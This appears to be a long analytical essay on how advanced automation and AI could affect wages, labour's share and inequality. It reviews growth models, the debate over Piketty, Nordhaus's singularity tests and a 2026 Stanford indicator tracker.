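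In the long run, saving may bring the rental cost of capital back to its old level, and the whole productivity gain then goes to wages. Korinek and colleagues cite Caselli and Manning for the result that technical progress cannot lower the average wage under these conditions. The result doesn't cover explosive growth, because when machines keep getting better at making machines, the return on capital rises and never falls back to its old level.

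### Perfect substitutes

If machines can replace people perfectly, output is AK + BL and the wage is B, however much capital there is. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of such machines to immigration. Immigrants with the same mix of skills as natives leave wages unchanged once firms have built enough equipment for everyone. Immigrants with different skills make natives better off on the whole, although natives who do the same jobs as the newcomers may lose. The machines are like the first kind of immigrant, arriving in ever greater numbers. Labour's share goes to zero and the wage stays constant, unless something raises B.

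### When capital leaves the workers

Wages can do worse than stand still if the capital that workers use moves elsewhere. Trammell and Korinek show how with an economy that can make the same good in two ways. One sector uses only robots. The other combines workers with ordinary equipment. Total output is

Y = A(1 − z)K + (zK)^α(BL)^(1−α).

Here z is the fraction of capital used as equipment for workers, A is the annual output of a unit of capital used as robots, and α is capital's share of income in the sector with workers. Owners put their capital wherever it earns more. While A is low, they use all of it to equip workers. Once A exceeds the return on equipment, they move capital into robots until the remaining equipment is scarce enough to earn A as well.

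If a worker produces $100,000 a year with $300,000 of equipment and α is one third, each dollar of equipment earns about 11 cents a year. Robots are worth building once they produce more than that per dollar. The table shows what happens if robots improve further while the total capital stock stays the same.

| Yearly output per dollar of robots | Equipment per worker | Wage | Total output per worker | Labour's share |
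|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 cents | $300,000 | $67,000 | $100,000 | 67% |
| 22 cents | $106,000 | $47,000 | $114,000 | 41% |
| 44 cents | $37,500 | $33,000 | $167,000 | 20% |

Output rises by two thirds and the wage halves. More saving doesn't help the worker, because owners turn every extra dollar of capital into robots. The wage now depends only on B and A, and Trammell and Korinek find that it rises only if

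growth of B > α/(1 − α) × growth of A.

With α at one third, wages rise only if workers' productivity, B, grows more than half as fast as robots improve. If robots improve by 10 per cent a year and B grows by 2 per cent, roughly the rate behind past wage growth, wages fall by 3 per cent a year and halve in about 23 years. Trammell and Korinek call such technology labour-depleting because it has the same effect on production as making each worker less productive. Such technology is consistent with Simon's rule, because the return on capital quadruples between the first and last rows.

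The example makes the outcome harsher by assuming that robots and workers make an identical good, so nothing that people make can become scarce and expensive. If customers saw any difference between the two products, the workers' version would gain value as robots made more of the other, and this would offset part of the fall.

### Wages after full automation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. In his model, growth requires "bottleneck" work but can continue without "supplementary" work. As computing power expands, firms automate all the bottleneck work but may permanently leave some supplementary work to people. Output becomes the sum of what computers and people contribute, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

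The wage in this economy converges to the opportunity cost of the computing power that could do the same job, which is what that power would earn in its best other use. If replacing an accountant takes computers that could earn 30,000 dollars a year elsewhere, a firm has no reason to pay an accountant much more than that. Labour's share then depends on how much work computers can do relative to people. Once computers can do 99 times as much work as the whole human workforce, people earn about 1 per cent of what the two earn together.

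Fortune (2026) reported the paper under the heading of jobs that aren't important enough to automate. This is good news for employment but not necessarily for pay, because the cost of computers that could do the work limits the wage whether or not a firm installs them. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, describe the central result as a decoupling of growth from human labour, which is more relevant to income.

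### Wages that rise and then fall

Workers may do very well until late in the transition to full automation. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Korinek and Suh in which wages climb as automation spreads and then drop to a low level. The task formula from the discussion of bottlenecks, 1/Y = m²/K + (1 − m)²/L, shows why. Suppose there are ten units of capital per worker, and each unit can do as much of any automated task as one person could.

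| Tasks done by machines | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation helps workers until about 70 per cent of tasks are automated, because they can concentrate on the tasks that limit overall output. Beyond that point, workers crowd into so few tasks that the output of those tasks is no longer scarce. At 91 per cent, another worker adds exactly as much to output as another machine, and further automation has no effect.

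The peak comes later if there is more capital. With 100 units per worker, the wage keeps rising until machines do about 90 per cent of tasks, and it reaches 30 before it falls. Automation hurts workers when it outpaces the supply of machines. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise robust but are less sure about the low final wage, because we can't tell from existing data how productive people would be in an economy where machines could do everything. Either way, decades of rising wages would not be evidence that wages will keep rising.

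### Land and other inputs that don't grow

Scarce land makes things worse for workers, since they have to share it with the machines. If better machines are the only source of progress and land has a fixed share of income, Trammell and Korinek's condition for rising wages amounts to

σ < 1 ÷ land's share of income.

With land's share at 5 per cent, wages rise as long as σ is below 20. If output grows a hundredfold and σ = 2, wages rise about ninefold, compared with tenfold in an economy without land. If machines replace people perfectly, the same growth in output lowers wages by about 22 per cent. That is a mild fall for so much growth, but without land wages would stay constant. General improvements that raise the productivity of people and machines equally don't prevent this fall, because under perfect replacement the wage moves with the return on capital, which settles at the level savers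 require.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) has the same condition, with buildings and ordinary machines in place of land. In its model, AI capital and labour combine with physical capital, which earns 33 per cent of income. AI lowers labour's share whenever σ between AI and labour exceeds one, but it lowers the wage only when σ exceeds 1/0.33, or about 3. Between those two values, workers get a smaller share and a higher wage. At the model's central value of 2, a 10 per cent increase in AI capital raises output by 1.4 per cent and the wage by 0.35 per cent, and reduces labour's share by 1 per cent of its previous level.

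The paper splits the wage effect into a productivity effect, the whole rise in output per worker, and a displacement effect, the fall in labour's share. The wage rises when the productivity effect is larger. The paper also notes that a σ of 3 is far above published estimates, although, as explained earlier, those estimates mostly describe machines that needed people to run them.

The threshold of 3 is a short-run number because it assumes that the amount of physical capital doesn't change as AI spreads. If firms add buildings and machines in step with output, the wage rises at any finite σ, just as it does in the simple CES case. The supply of land is nearly fixed, but land's share is small. The threshold over decades is therefore probably much closer to 20 than to 3, unless energy or materials become a much larger cost than they are now.

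### Fast growth with a steady labour share

Labour keeps its share when growth takes off in one case, the economy mentioned earlier in which machines make more machines without labour but consumption goods need both capital and labour, in a Cobb-Douglas combination. Wages there rise as fast as consumption. If capital's share in consumption goods is one third, workers still receive two thirds of consumption spending.

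Trammell and Korinek see some resemblance between this case and recent decades, when manufacturing became more capital-intensive while consumer services kept employing many people. But the case depends on σ being exactly one in consumption goods. If σ there were even 1.25, capital growth of 30 per cent a year would cut labour's share of consumption spending from two thirds to one fifth in about 35 years.

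### Work that people want a person to do

Customers may also insist that a person do the work, as in Imas's relational sector. That would slow growth, but it could limit how far wages fall. Korinek's list of such work, which he and Trammell present as a conjecture, includes childcare, sport and the arts, religious services, and oversight of AI systems, with humans as the final judges of what those systems should value.

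How much this would be worth depends on how people's spending changes as they get richer. A hundredfold rise in output, from 100 to 10,000, would raise total wages from 60 to 500 if people spent 5 per cent of their income on services from other people however rich they became, and nobody earned wages in any other way. Workers would be about eight times better off, even though their share of output would fall from 60 to 5 per cent.

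Trammell and Korinek's comparison with horses and sailing boats is less encouraging. Motor vehicles and motorboats took over most of their work, yet total inflation-adjusted spending on each has fluctuated without heading towards zero. If human services went the same way, total wages would stay roughly constant while the economy grew many times larger. They conclude that economic theory can't predict what these old-fashioned services will cost. That seems right, since the cost depends on taste, and nobody has observed the tastes of people a hundred times richer than today's.

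### Unequal effects among workers

The average wage can rise while many people lose. Trammell and Korinek note that their land model also works if the scarce input is a skill. Workers who have the skill gain as machines become plentiful, but workers whom machines can replace don't, unless they can learn it. Hémous and Olsen, whom they cite, explain rising wage inequality this way.

Which workers count as skilled in this sense may change. Past automation mostly replaced routine work, while in Anthropic's scenarios AI affects only cognitive occupations.

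| Extreme scenario, start of 2030 | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Wage in cognitive occupations | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | +33.6% |
| Average wage | +9.7% |
| Total labour income | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +81% |

The average wage rises by almost 10 per cent, but total labour income barely changes because so many people are out of work. Electricians and carers do well because machines have made everything except their work more plentiful. Even in the substantial scenario, labour's share falls by four points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

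The model probably understates how unevenly the losses would fall. In the model, a displaced accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, and everyone within a group earns the same. The workers who gain also face no competition from robots, so their gains would last only as long as physical work remained hard to automate.

Experiments with current AI tools give mixed evidence on which workers gain. In the studies that Trammell and Korinek collect, AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers in coding, customer service, writing, product design, advertising and legal analysis. It widened the gap in debating and among entrepreneurs in developing countries. These studies measured what people produce with the tool's help, so they provide little evidence about pay once the tool can work alone.

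Korinek and colleagues calculate that transferring about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep cognitive workers' income where it would otherwise have been and still leave everyone else more than 20 per cent better off. They add that transfers on this scale in response to new technology have no precedent.

### Ownership and the quarrel over Piketty

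People who own a proportionate share of the economy's capital have little to fear from a falling labour share, because they get back in dividends what they lose in wages. Most people own much less than that. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that the wealthiest 1 per cent of American households hold 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the bottom half hold 1 per cent. Around a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. Poorer families with some wealth often hold it in their homes, and Trammell and Patel doubt that a leap in automation will add much to the value of a modest house in Kansas City.

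Their essay revives Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when σ was below one and accumulating capital lowered its return enough to limit inequality. With σ above one, the return would fall too little to do this, and they think Piketty's forecast would come true.

The speed of growth also affects how quickly wealth gaps widen. Suppose two families live entirely on returns from capital, and one reinvests 90 per cent of its income while the other reinvests 80 per cent. At a return of 5 per cent, the thriftier family takes about 145 years to double its wealth relative to the other. At 30 per cent, it takes 29 years. Large investors may also get better returns, because the fastest-growing firms are often closed to public investors. Trammell and Patel report that private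 firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

Poor countries have been able to catch up by equipping workers who were short of machines, and young people by saving out of their wages. Neither would be possible if labour earned almost nothing relative to capital. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries, would be essentially the only way to limit inequality. They would tax large inheritances especially because, they argue, people care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves.

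Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that capital's share of income could rise from 30 to 70 per cent and stop there, well short of 100 per cent. For labour's share to vanish while σ is finite, capital has to accumulate for ever, so its return must always exceed the return savers demand plus losses from wear and obsolescence. Fast progress makes this harder because new chips reduce the value of older ones. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want a 3 per cent return, the hardware has to keep earning more than 33 per cent a year, however much of it accumulates.

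Obsolescence raises the return that capital must earn, but this is less of an obstacle than Albrecht suggests. Steady improvement in capital quality raises the required return by only a fixed amount, while the actual return in Nordhaus's model keeps rising and eventually exceeds it. A scarce input that machines replace badly would be a better reason to expect accumulation to stop. In the simple case where output is AK + BL, machines replace labour perfectly, yet the wage stays at B and labour's share falls only as capital accumulates. This contradicts Albrecht's claim that perfect replacement makes labour worthless.

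Albrecht's stronger point is that in the decades before any such end state, savers who insist on a certain return after tax will respond to a capital tax by building less capital. Firms then pay more for the capital that remains, and by Simon's rule, wages must fall. The more easily capital can move or shrink, the more of the tax workers pay. Trammell and Patel admit that taxing capital would slow growth, and by more than it does today. But whether it lowers wages depends on how capital is used. In the two-sector economy with robots already in use, the robots' productivity fixes the return before tax, so a tax on all capital slows accumulation but does not change the wage. Albrecht is probably right about an economy in which most capital still equips workers, and Trammell and Patel about one in which it doesn't.

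A tax on consumption might avoid part of the problem. *Dos Capital*, a survey of the dispute by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports Tom Holden's argument that what matters is inequality in consumption, not in ownership, so governments should tax consumption and leave investment alone. Trammell and Patel have since added a note accepting that, in an economy where machines do everything, a flat consumption tax with the revenue paid out equally to everyone would discourage neither saving nor spending. But it would not stop ownership from becoming more concentrated, and they worry about the power that comes with ownership as well as the income.

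Mowshowitz doubts that the inequality itself would be a problem. If output rises a hundredfold, a tax of 1 per cent of output would raise as much as the whole economy used to produce, which would be plenty for people with no capital. Trammell and Patel don't dispute the abundance, and they write in a later note that wages may even be very high in absolute terms. Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that the essay assumes humans still own the capital, governments still enforce their claims to it, and voters whose work nobody needs can still get a tax passed. If AI systems could own property, the best investors among them might end up with most of it. Trammell and Patel answer only the worry about voters. They argue that people can keep political power without being needed for production, partly because many could still do great damage, though few democracies have had to rely on that threat.

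## Nordhaus's tests for an approaching acceleration

An economy heading toward a point where capital receives nearly all income should look different from a steadily growing one long before it gets there. Nordhaus uses his growth model to work out which statistics would show the difference, then examines them for the United States. He borrows differential diagnosis from medicine, where a useful symptom is one that the suspected illness causes and other illnesses don't. Capital's share of income is an example, since it rises if improving machines are replacing labor but stays constant under balanced growth. Faster productivity growth is the model's most important prediction, but Nordhaus considers it a weaker sign because it could have other causes, such as a cheap new source of energy.

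### How the list of tests changed

The 2015 version of the paper has seven tests. The 2017 draft drops two of them and adds two others. It also reports the test of consumer spending separately, because Nordhaus had concluded that changes in what people buy can't make growth rise without limit.

| What should happen if growth is about to accelerate | 2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend more on fast-improving goods | Negative | Negative, but not counted |
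| σ between capital and labour is above one | – | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster | Negative | – |
| The capital-output ratio rises ever faster | Negative | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Positive | Positive |
| Wage growth rises | Negative | – |
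| Hidden productivity growth appears outside information technology | – | Negative |

According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Nordhaus's 2021 article has the same six supply-side tests as the 2017 draft. In the article, Nordhaus concludes that the Singularity is not near. He calls this conclusion tentative, but says the tests can give early warning of a Singularity.

The article's data are older than its publication date suggests. In the accompanying archive, *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus last changed the capital-stock spreadsheet in June 2014 and the productivity spreadsheets in August and September 2019. The published productivity figures may therefore differ slightly from those in the drafts, while the capital-stock data probably still end in 2012.

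Nordhaus's tests overlap, so the number of negative results is less informative than it looks. The same slow growth after 2000 counts against the model in the tests of productivity, wages, and capital goods prices, which he measured relative to wages.

A negative result is also evidence against only this model. Robin Hanson notes in *Failed Singularity Model* (Overcoming Bias) that the 2015 data contradict four of the model's six supply-side predictions, but adds that many other models of a singularity are possible. In Trammell and Korinek's model of rising wages, for example, full automation eventually comes whether or not economic data suggest it is close.

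### Substitution in production and in spending

In the model, better capital raises capital's share of income only if σ is above one. A σ above one is therefore a precondition for acceleration rather than a symptom of it. Nordhaus calls the evidence ambiguous because his estimate for 1948 to 2014 is either 1.08 or 0.66, depending on what he assumes about technology. This test overlaps with the test of capital's share, since he estimates σ from how that share changed as capital per worker grew.

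The consumer test, described earlier alongside Baumol's cost disease, uses the equation

change in log spending share = constant + b × change in log relative price + error.

If b is negative, goods gain a larger share of spending as they get cheaper, and consumption growth tends to rise. The estimate of b is 0.19 when four periods between 1929 and 2013 are combined, so a good whose relative price falls by 10 per cent loses about 2 per cent of its spending share. The estimate is 0.90 for 1948 to 1969, about zero for 1969 to 1990, and −0.17 for 1990 to 2013, though the last figure is imprecise.

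### Productivity and wages

With a fixed workforce, output growth in the model equals capital's share multiplied by the growth rate of effective capital. Both rise, so output per worker grows ever faster.

Nordhaus tested whether total factor productivity growth was accelerating. In the 2015 version of his paper, total factor productivity in American private business grew by an average of 1.3 per cent a year between 1949 and 2014, with no acceleration after 1990. The 2017 draft goes back to 1890 and finds that productivity growth rose until the 1950s and has been much slower since 1970. Between 2000 and 2014 it was 1.0 per cent a year.

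Output per worker would have been a more sensitive measure than total factor productivity. In the simulated economy described earlier, where σ is 1.25 and capital quality rises by 10 per cent a year, output per worker is growing by 49 per cent a year by year 70. Total factor productivity is growing by only about 9 per cent if statisticians count capital by cost, and by even less if they count it by performance, as American statisticians partly do. The choice of measure probably didn't change the result, though, since growth in output per person had also slowed.

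The wage test follows from the rule that wages grow at 1/σ times the growth rate of output per worker. If σ isn't too large, wage growth should rise with output growth. Nordhaus counted benefits such as health insurance as part of pay, and adjusted pay for the prices of everything the economy produces. The table shows the results alongside his data on capital.

| Average yearly change | 1960–90 | 1990–2000 | 2000–12 |
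|---|---|---|---|
| Real pay, whole economy* | +1.8% | +2.0% | +1.1% |
| Real pay, private business* | +2.3% | +2.6% | +1.5% |
| Price of capital relative to wages | −1.4% | −1.5% | −0.5% |
| All private capital relative to output | −0.5% | −1.2% | −0.2% |
| Information-processing equipment relative to output | +6.4% | +5.5% | +3.9% |
| Software relative to output | +18.2% | +10.2% | +3.2% |

*The last period for pay runs to 2013.

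Wage growth rose slightly in the 1990s and then fell by almost half. In 2017, Nordhaus kept these figures in an appendix but no longer used them as a test. Dropping the test was sensible, since wages can stagnate or fall even during explosive growth.

### Capital goods prices and the capital-output ratio

As information capital makes up more of the economy's capital, the average price of capital goods should fall at a rate approaching that of computer prices. Wages should also rise faster, so capital goods should get cheaper relative to labour at an increasing rate. In the American data, the decline slowed to 0.5 per cent a year after 2000. None of the categories of capital that Nordhaus examined got cheaper faster than before.

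Even the slow decline in the price of capital relative to wages came from rising wages rather than cheaper capital. Between 2000 and 2012, that relative price fell by 0.5 per cent a year while real wages rose by 1.1 per cent a year, so capital became about 0.6 per cent a year more expensive relative to output in general. This happened because private capital is mostly buildings. In 2012, houses, offices and other structures made up 78 per cent of its value, equipment 16 per cent and intellectual property 6 per cent.

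The capital-output ratio is harder to interpret because its direction depends on how economists measure capital. Nordhaus measures capital by its performance and expects the ratio to rise ever faster. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab left this test out of its indicators, partly because each unit of capital would eventually produce more and more output, which would make the ratio fall.

The ratio of capital to output can fall by one measure of capital while rising by another. In the simulated economy, capital counted by cost falls relative to output by about 2 per cent a year at first and 6 per cent a year by year 70. Capital counted by performance, or effective capital, rises relative to output by about 8 per cent a year at first, 7 per cent in year 50 and 4 per cent in year 70. The rise slows because output becomes proportional to effective capital once machines do nearly everything. Nordhaus's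 model therefore predicts that the ratio will rise, but not that the rise will accelerate, as his test requires.

In the American data, total private capital, partly adjusted for quality, fell relative to output in all three periods. The ratios for information-processing equipment and software rose quickly, but these assets were too small a part of total capital to reverse the overall decline. The table of these ratios in the 2017 draft appears to contain an error. It gives growth of 4.1 per cent a year after 2000 for intellectual property and 1.8 per cent for non-residential intellectual property, although Nordhaus treats the two as identical in his table of capital shares.

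The test for a rising ratio of capital to output mostly repeats the test for a falling relative price of capital. If the value of capital stays equal to three years of output, its quantity can rise relative to output only if its relative price falls. Buildings became more expensive, so both tests were likely to fail no matter how quickly computers improved.

### The two shares

In 2015 Nordhaus suggested that the most useful tests might be capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. Both are calculated at current prices, which makes them fairly resistant to errors in measuring quality.

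Suppose a firm spends $1 million on new servers, and statisticians don't notice that the servers are twice as fast as last year's. They record twice the true price per unit of computing and half the true quantity. These errors distort measured productivity and the real capital-output ratio, but they cancel when price is multiplied by quantity, so recorded spending is still $1 million.

The tests are less protected from measurement error when they use the value of existing capital. Statisticians estimate what an old server is worth today partly from how much the price of computing has fallen since the firm bought it. If they underestimate that fall, they overvalue the server. Computers wear out or become obsolete quickly, which limits the error. Nordhaus therefore calls these tests largely, but not completely, immune to measurement problems.

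Capital's share of income rises in the model because effective capital grows faster than labour and σ is above one. Nordhaus defines capital income as everything except labour compensation. He estimates that capital's share in the whole American economy rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year after 1990 and by 0.47 points a year after 2000. In non-farm businesses, it rose by 0.42 points a year after 2000.

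These estimates may be somewhat too high because they seem to measure the change from an earlier trend that was slightly downward. If so, the net rise after 2000 was about 0.45 points a year for the whole economy and 0.32 for business. Nordhaus's measure of capital income also includes mineral royalties and some income that the self-employed earn by working. He cites research by Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin and by Rognlie suggesting that much of the increase may come from housing or measurement problems, so he treats his figures as an upper bound.

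The cause of the rise in capital's share is also uncertain. Nordhaus says further research would have to establish whether improvements in capital, especially information capital, were responsible. In Jones and Liu's framework, capital's share can rise even while growth weakens.

Information capital should make up a growing share of the capital stock as it gets cheaper and firms substitute it for other kinds of capital. The share did rise, but slowly.

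| Share of the value of private capital | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| *of which computers* | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Intellectual property | 2.8% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| *of which software* | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Both together | 4.6% | 9.1% | 10.1% |

Computers' share of capital fell after 1990, although the model predicts a rising share for the capital that improves fastest. Research and development made up more than half of intellectual property in 2012, and it counts as information capital only under a broad definition. The positive result therefore depends mainly on software and research.

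### Why 20 per cent growth seemed a century away

For the two tests with positive results, Nordhaus estimated when growth might reach 20 per cent a year. In his simulation, growth passes that rate when capital's share of income passes 80 per cent, so he calculated when the American economy would reach that share.

The capital share was about 40 per cent in 2015 and had another 40 percentage points to rise. At 0.47 points a year, that would take 85 years, until about 2100. Nordhaus adds a margin of 20 years either way for the choice of sample period, and his summary table rounds the 85 years up to 100.

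The margin is too narrow even if capital's share rises in a straight line. At the trend since 1990, about 0.2 percentage points a year, the share would reach 80 per cent around 2215. At the net trend for business since 2000, a share starting from 40 per cent would reach 80 per cent around 2140.

Nordhaus extrapolated capital's share of income in a straight line, but he assumed that information capital's share of the capital stock would keep growing at a constant percentage rate. That rate was about 1.5 per cent a year between 1960 and 2012, which would take the share from 10 to 80 per cent by around 2150. A straight line would have put that date later than 2600. Using constant percentage growth for capital's share of income would have moved the date for that test from 2100 to about 2074.

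The 80 per cent marker also fits information capital less well, because it comes from capital's share of income in a model with only one kind of capital, whereas the test measures information capital's share of the capital stock. Computers and software lose value quickly, so they have to earn more per dollar each year than buildings do. Information capital could therefore receive most capital income while making up a smaller part of the stock.

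In the growth model, capital's share follows an S-shaped path if effective capital per worker grows at a constant rate. The path is nearly straight between 40 and 80 per cent. If the share initially rises by 0.47 percentage points a year, it takes about 92 years to reach 80 per cent, slightly longer than it would at a steady 0.47 points a year.

Investment makes the larger difference because it speeds up along with output, which makes capital's share rise faster. The next table compares the straight line with two versions of the full model. In both versions, capital's share starts at 40 per cent in 2015 and initially rises by 0.47 points a year. Both also have a fixed workforce and the same saving, depreciation and starting value of capital as the earlier examples.

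| Path | Output growth in 2015 | Capital's share passes 80% | Output growth passes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | – | 2100 | 2100, by assumption |
| Model with σ at 1.25 and quality rising 7.8% a year | 3.9% | 2074 | 2074 |
| Model with σ at 1.65 and quality rising 3% a year | 2.0% | 2089 | 2130 |

With σ at 1.25, as in Nordhaus's simulation, the curve brings the date forward by about 25 years. But this version requires the economy to have been growing by almost 4 per cent a year in 2015, and actual growth was slower. The other version starts from a more realistic 2 per cent. At that growth rate, σ has to be higher and capital has to improve more slowly for capital's share to rise as fast as it actually did.

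In that more realistic version, growth is only about 7 per cent a year when capital's share reaches 80 per cent, and growth takes another four decades to reach 20 per cent. The 80 per cent marker works in Nordhaus's simulation because effective capital is by then growing by about 25 per cent a year, and 80 per cent of 25 is 20. The marker would be different if capital improved at a different rate.

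It is therefore unclear whether the straight line gives a date that is too late or too early. The more basic weakness is that all these paths assume σ and the pace of improvement stay as they were in the early 2000s. If AI made machines better substitutes for people, capital's share could start rising much faster, and a curve fitted to the earlier data would not predict when.

### Growth that the statistics might miss

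Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that Silicon Valley was producing an explosion of productivity that official statistics missed. If a price index does not account for an improvement in quality, it overstates the price and so understates real output. The productivity test could then miss an acceleration that is already under way.

Nordhaus accepts that some output goes unmeasured. In 2016, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not explicitly adjust for the quality of mobile phones. The camera in an iPhone 6 cost about 20 dollars to make and could replace a separate camera costing 100 to 200 dollars. He roughly estimates the benefit from the extra photographs at 25 billion dollars a year, about a tenth of what consumers spent on phones, telecommunications and internet access.

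But those products made up only 2.3 per cent of consumer spending. Nordhaus cites Hausman's estimate that adding mobile phones late to official price data biased the telecommunications figures by about 2 percentage points a year. A similar error today would understate total consumption growth by only about 0.05 percentage points.

Most information technology goes to businesses, which bought 77 per cent of the $1,217 billion worth sold in the United States in 2002. Errors in measuring these purchases affect measured total output less than errors in measuring consumer purchases, because the benefits appear in the output of the businesses that use the technology. Suppose an airline uses underpriced internet services to keep its planes fuller. Statisticians underestimate the technology it uses but count the extra passengers, so the airline's measured productivity rises.

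If computers and software are improving much faster than the statistics show, productivity should accelerate in the industries that use them. To test for this hidden productivity growth, Nordhaus compared growth in total factor productivity between 1987 and 2000 with growth between 2000 and 2014.

| Industry | 1987–2000 | 2000–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronics | 11.0% | 4.5% |
| Air transport | 2.1% | 3.2% |
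| Rail transport | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Warehousing | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Securities and investments | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Data processing and internet publishing | −5.0% | 3.0% |

Growth rose in 14 of the 34 industries and sectors in the full list and fell in the other 20. Nordhaus finds no general acceleration and no obvious pattern among the industries that sped up. Four of the five largest increases were in the information sector or its branches, such as data processing and broadcasting, but these provide little evidence about the rest of the economy. The test works best where output is easy to measure, as with steel or maize. It could miss gains in health care or finance, where statisticians struggle to measure what customers receive.

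Errors in measuring what consumers buy directly cannot show up at a later stage of production. Nordhaus puts consumer purchases of information technology at about 2.5 per cent of GDP and supposes that statistics understate their productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year, which he considers an upper limit. In both drafts, he calculates that this would hide 0.025 percentage points of growth a year, but the correct figure is 0.25 (2.5 per cent of 10).

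Free services are a further problem because national accounts value them at their market price of zero. In the 2015 version, Nordhaus estimated the missing value from the time people spend online. He assumed that 245 million adults used the internet for 1.5 hours a day, a third of it for personal purposes, and that each personal hour was worth 9 dollars more than whatever it replaced. He put the total at 135 billion dollars a year, or 0.7 per cent of GDP. But these assumptions give about 400 billion dollars, or 2 per cent of GDP, so he seems to have divided by three twice. Spread over the 20 years from 1995, the corrected figure adds 0.1 percentage points to annual growth instead of his 0.04.

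The corrected errors are large enough to matter for the productivity slowdown but too small to hide an acceleration. Adding 0.25 percentage points to the 1.0 per cent growth in total factor productivity after 2000 would bring it close to the postwar average of 1.3 per cent. Earlier statistics also missed benefits, and Nordhaus cites Robert Gordon's argument that the unmeasured gains from older inventions, such as indoor plumbing, anaesthetics and antibiotics, were far larger than those from information technology.

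## What the indicators show in 2026 and how far to trust them

Nordhaus's data predate the current generation of AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* (2026) continues his exercise for the United States with monthly updates. Its team includes Philip Trammell and Erik Brynjolfsson, the lab's director.

### The twelve indicators

The lab keeps three of Nordhaus's six tests: rising productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital. It drops the test of σ because up-to-date estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It also drops hidden productivity growth, which standard accounts leave out by definition, but plans to add its own measure. It drops the capital-output ratio because it can't say which way the ratio should move.

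The lab replaces them with growth in output and in output per hour, real interest rates, energy use, and the share of a product's price that goes to the owners of capital. Information capital is split into three series, which brings the total to twelve indicators. The table shows the grades from 1 July 2026.

| Indicator | Evidence of transformation |
|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
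| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research | Mild |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild |
| Output growth | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral |
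| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any sector | Neutral |
| Growth in primary energy use | Neutral |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note, listed two strong, three mild and seven neutral grades in May. The lab sees no decisive evidence in these grades. The change from an earlier version of the page, the *Takeoff Tracker*, seems to be in interest rates, which that version graded neutral.

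### How the lab grades them

For each indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to past data, usually from 1997 to 2019, and allows for deviations that carry over from one year to the next. It then simulates thousands of paths the indicator could have taken afterwards if nothing new had happened, and compares the latest one-year average with the simulated values. An average in the top 5 per cent counts as strong evidence, one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild evidence, and one in the bottom fifth as contradictory evidence.

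The lab centres each indicator's range on its trend, held flat from 2010, so an indicator that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually earn a strong grade. Suppose a share stood at 35 per cent in 2010, had been rising by 0.2 percentage points a year, and typically strayed 1.5 points from its trend. The cut-off for strong evidence would be about 37.5 per cent, which the share would cross around 2022 without speeding up. This applies to both indicators that the lab graded strong, since its notes describe each as continuing its historical upward trend.

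The choice is defensible, though. For indicators that are shares, the lab fits the trend to the logarithm of share ÷ (1 − share). For capital's share, this is the logarithm of capital's income relative to labour's, which rises in a straight line in Nordhaus's model if effective capital per worker grows at a constant rate. An economy on its way to explosive growth could therefore show no break in this series, but an economy where capital's share rises for some other reason and then stops could also show none.

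If the indicators were independent and nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of the twelve would be graded mild or strong by chance on average, and six or more would be only about 2 per cent of the time. The July score is less impressive than those odds imply, because the indicators aren't independent (a single wave of data-centre building can raise several of them) and some were drifting upwards long before modern AI.

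### How nearly machines reproduce themselves

The most original of the new indicators is the network-adjusted private capital share. It is the part of a good's price that eventually reaches the owners of capital, after subtracting wages at every stage of the supply chain:

network share = own capital income + sum of (spending on each input × that input's network share),

with everything measured per dollar of sales. Suppose a server maker keeps 30 cents of each dollar as capital income, pays 10 cents in wages and spends 60 cents on parts. Counting only its own operations, capital gets three quarters of the income. If the makers of the parts, with all their own suppliers, pay half of their revenue to labour, the network share is 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.5, or 60 per cent. Dismissing every remaining worker at the server maker would raise it only to 70 per cent.

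At a network share of 100 per cent, machines could make more machines with no paid human work in the chain. Below that, the need for labour still limits replication. If production is Cobb-Douglas and the workforce is fixed, doubling the capital throughout the chain raises server output by 52 per cent when the network share is 60 per cent, and by 93 per cent when it is 95 per cent.

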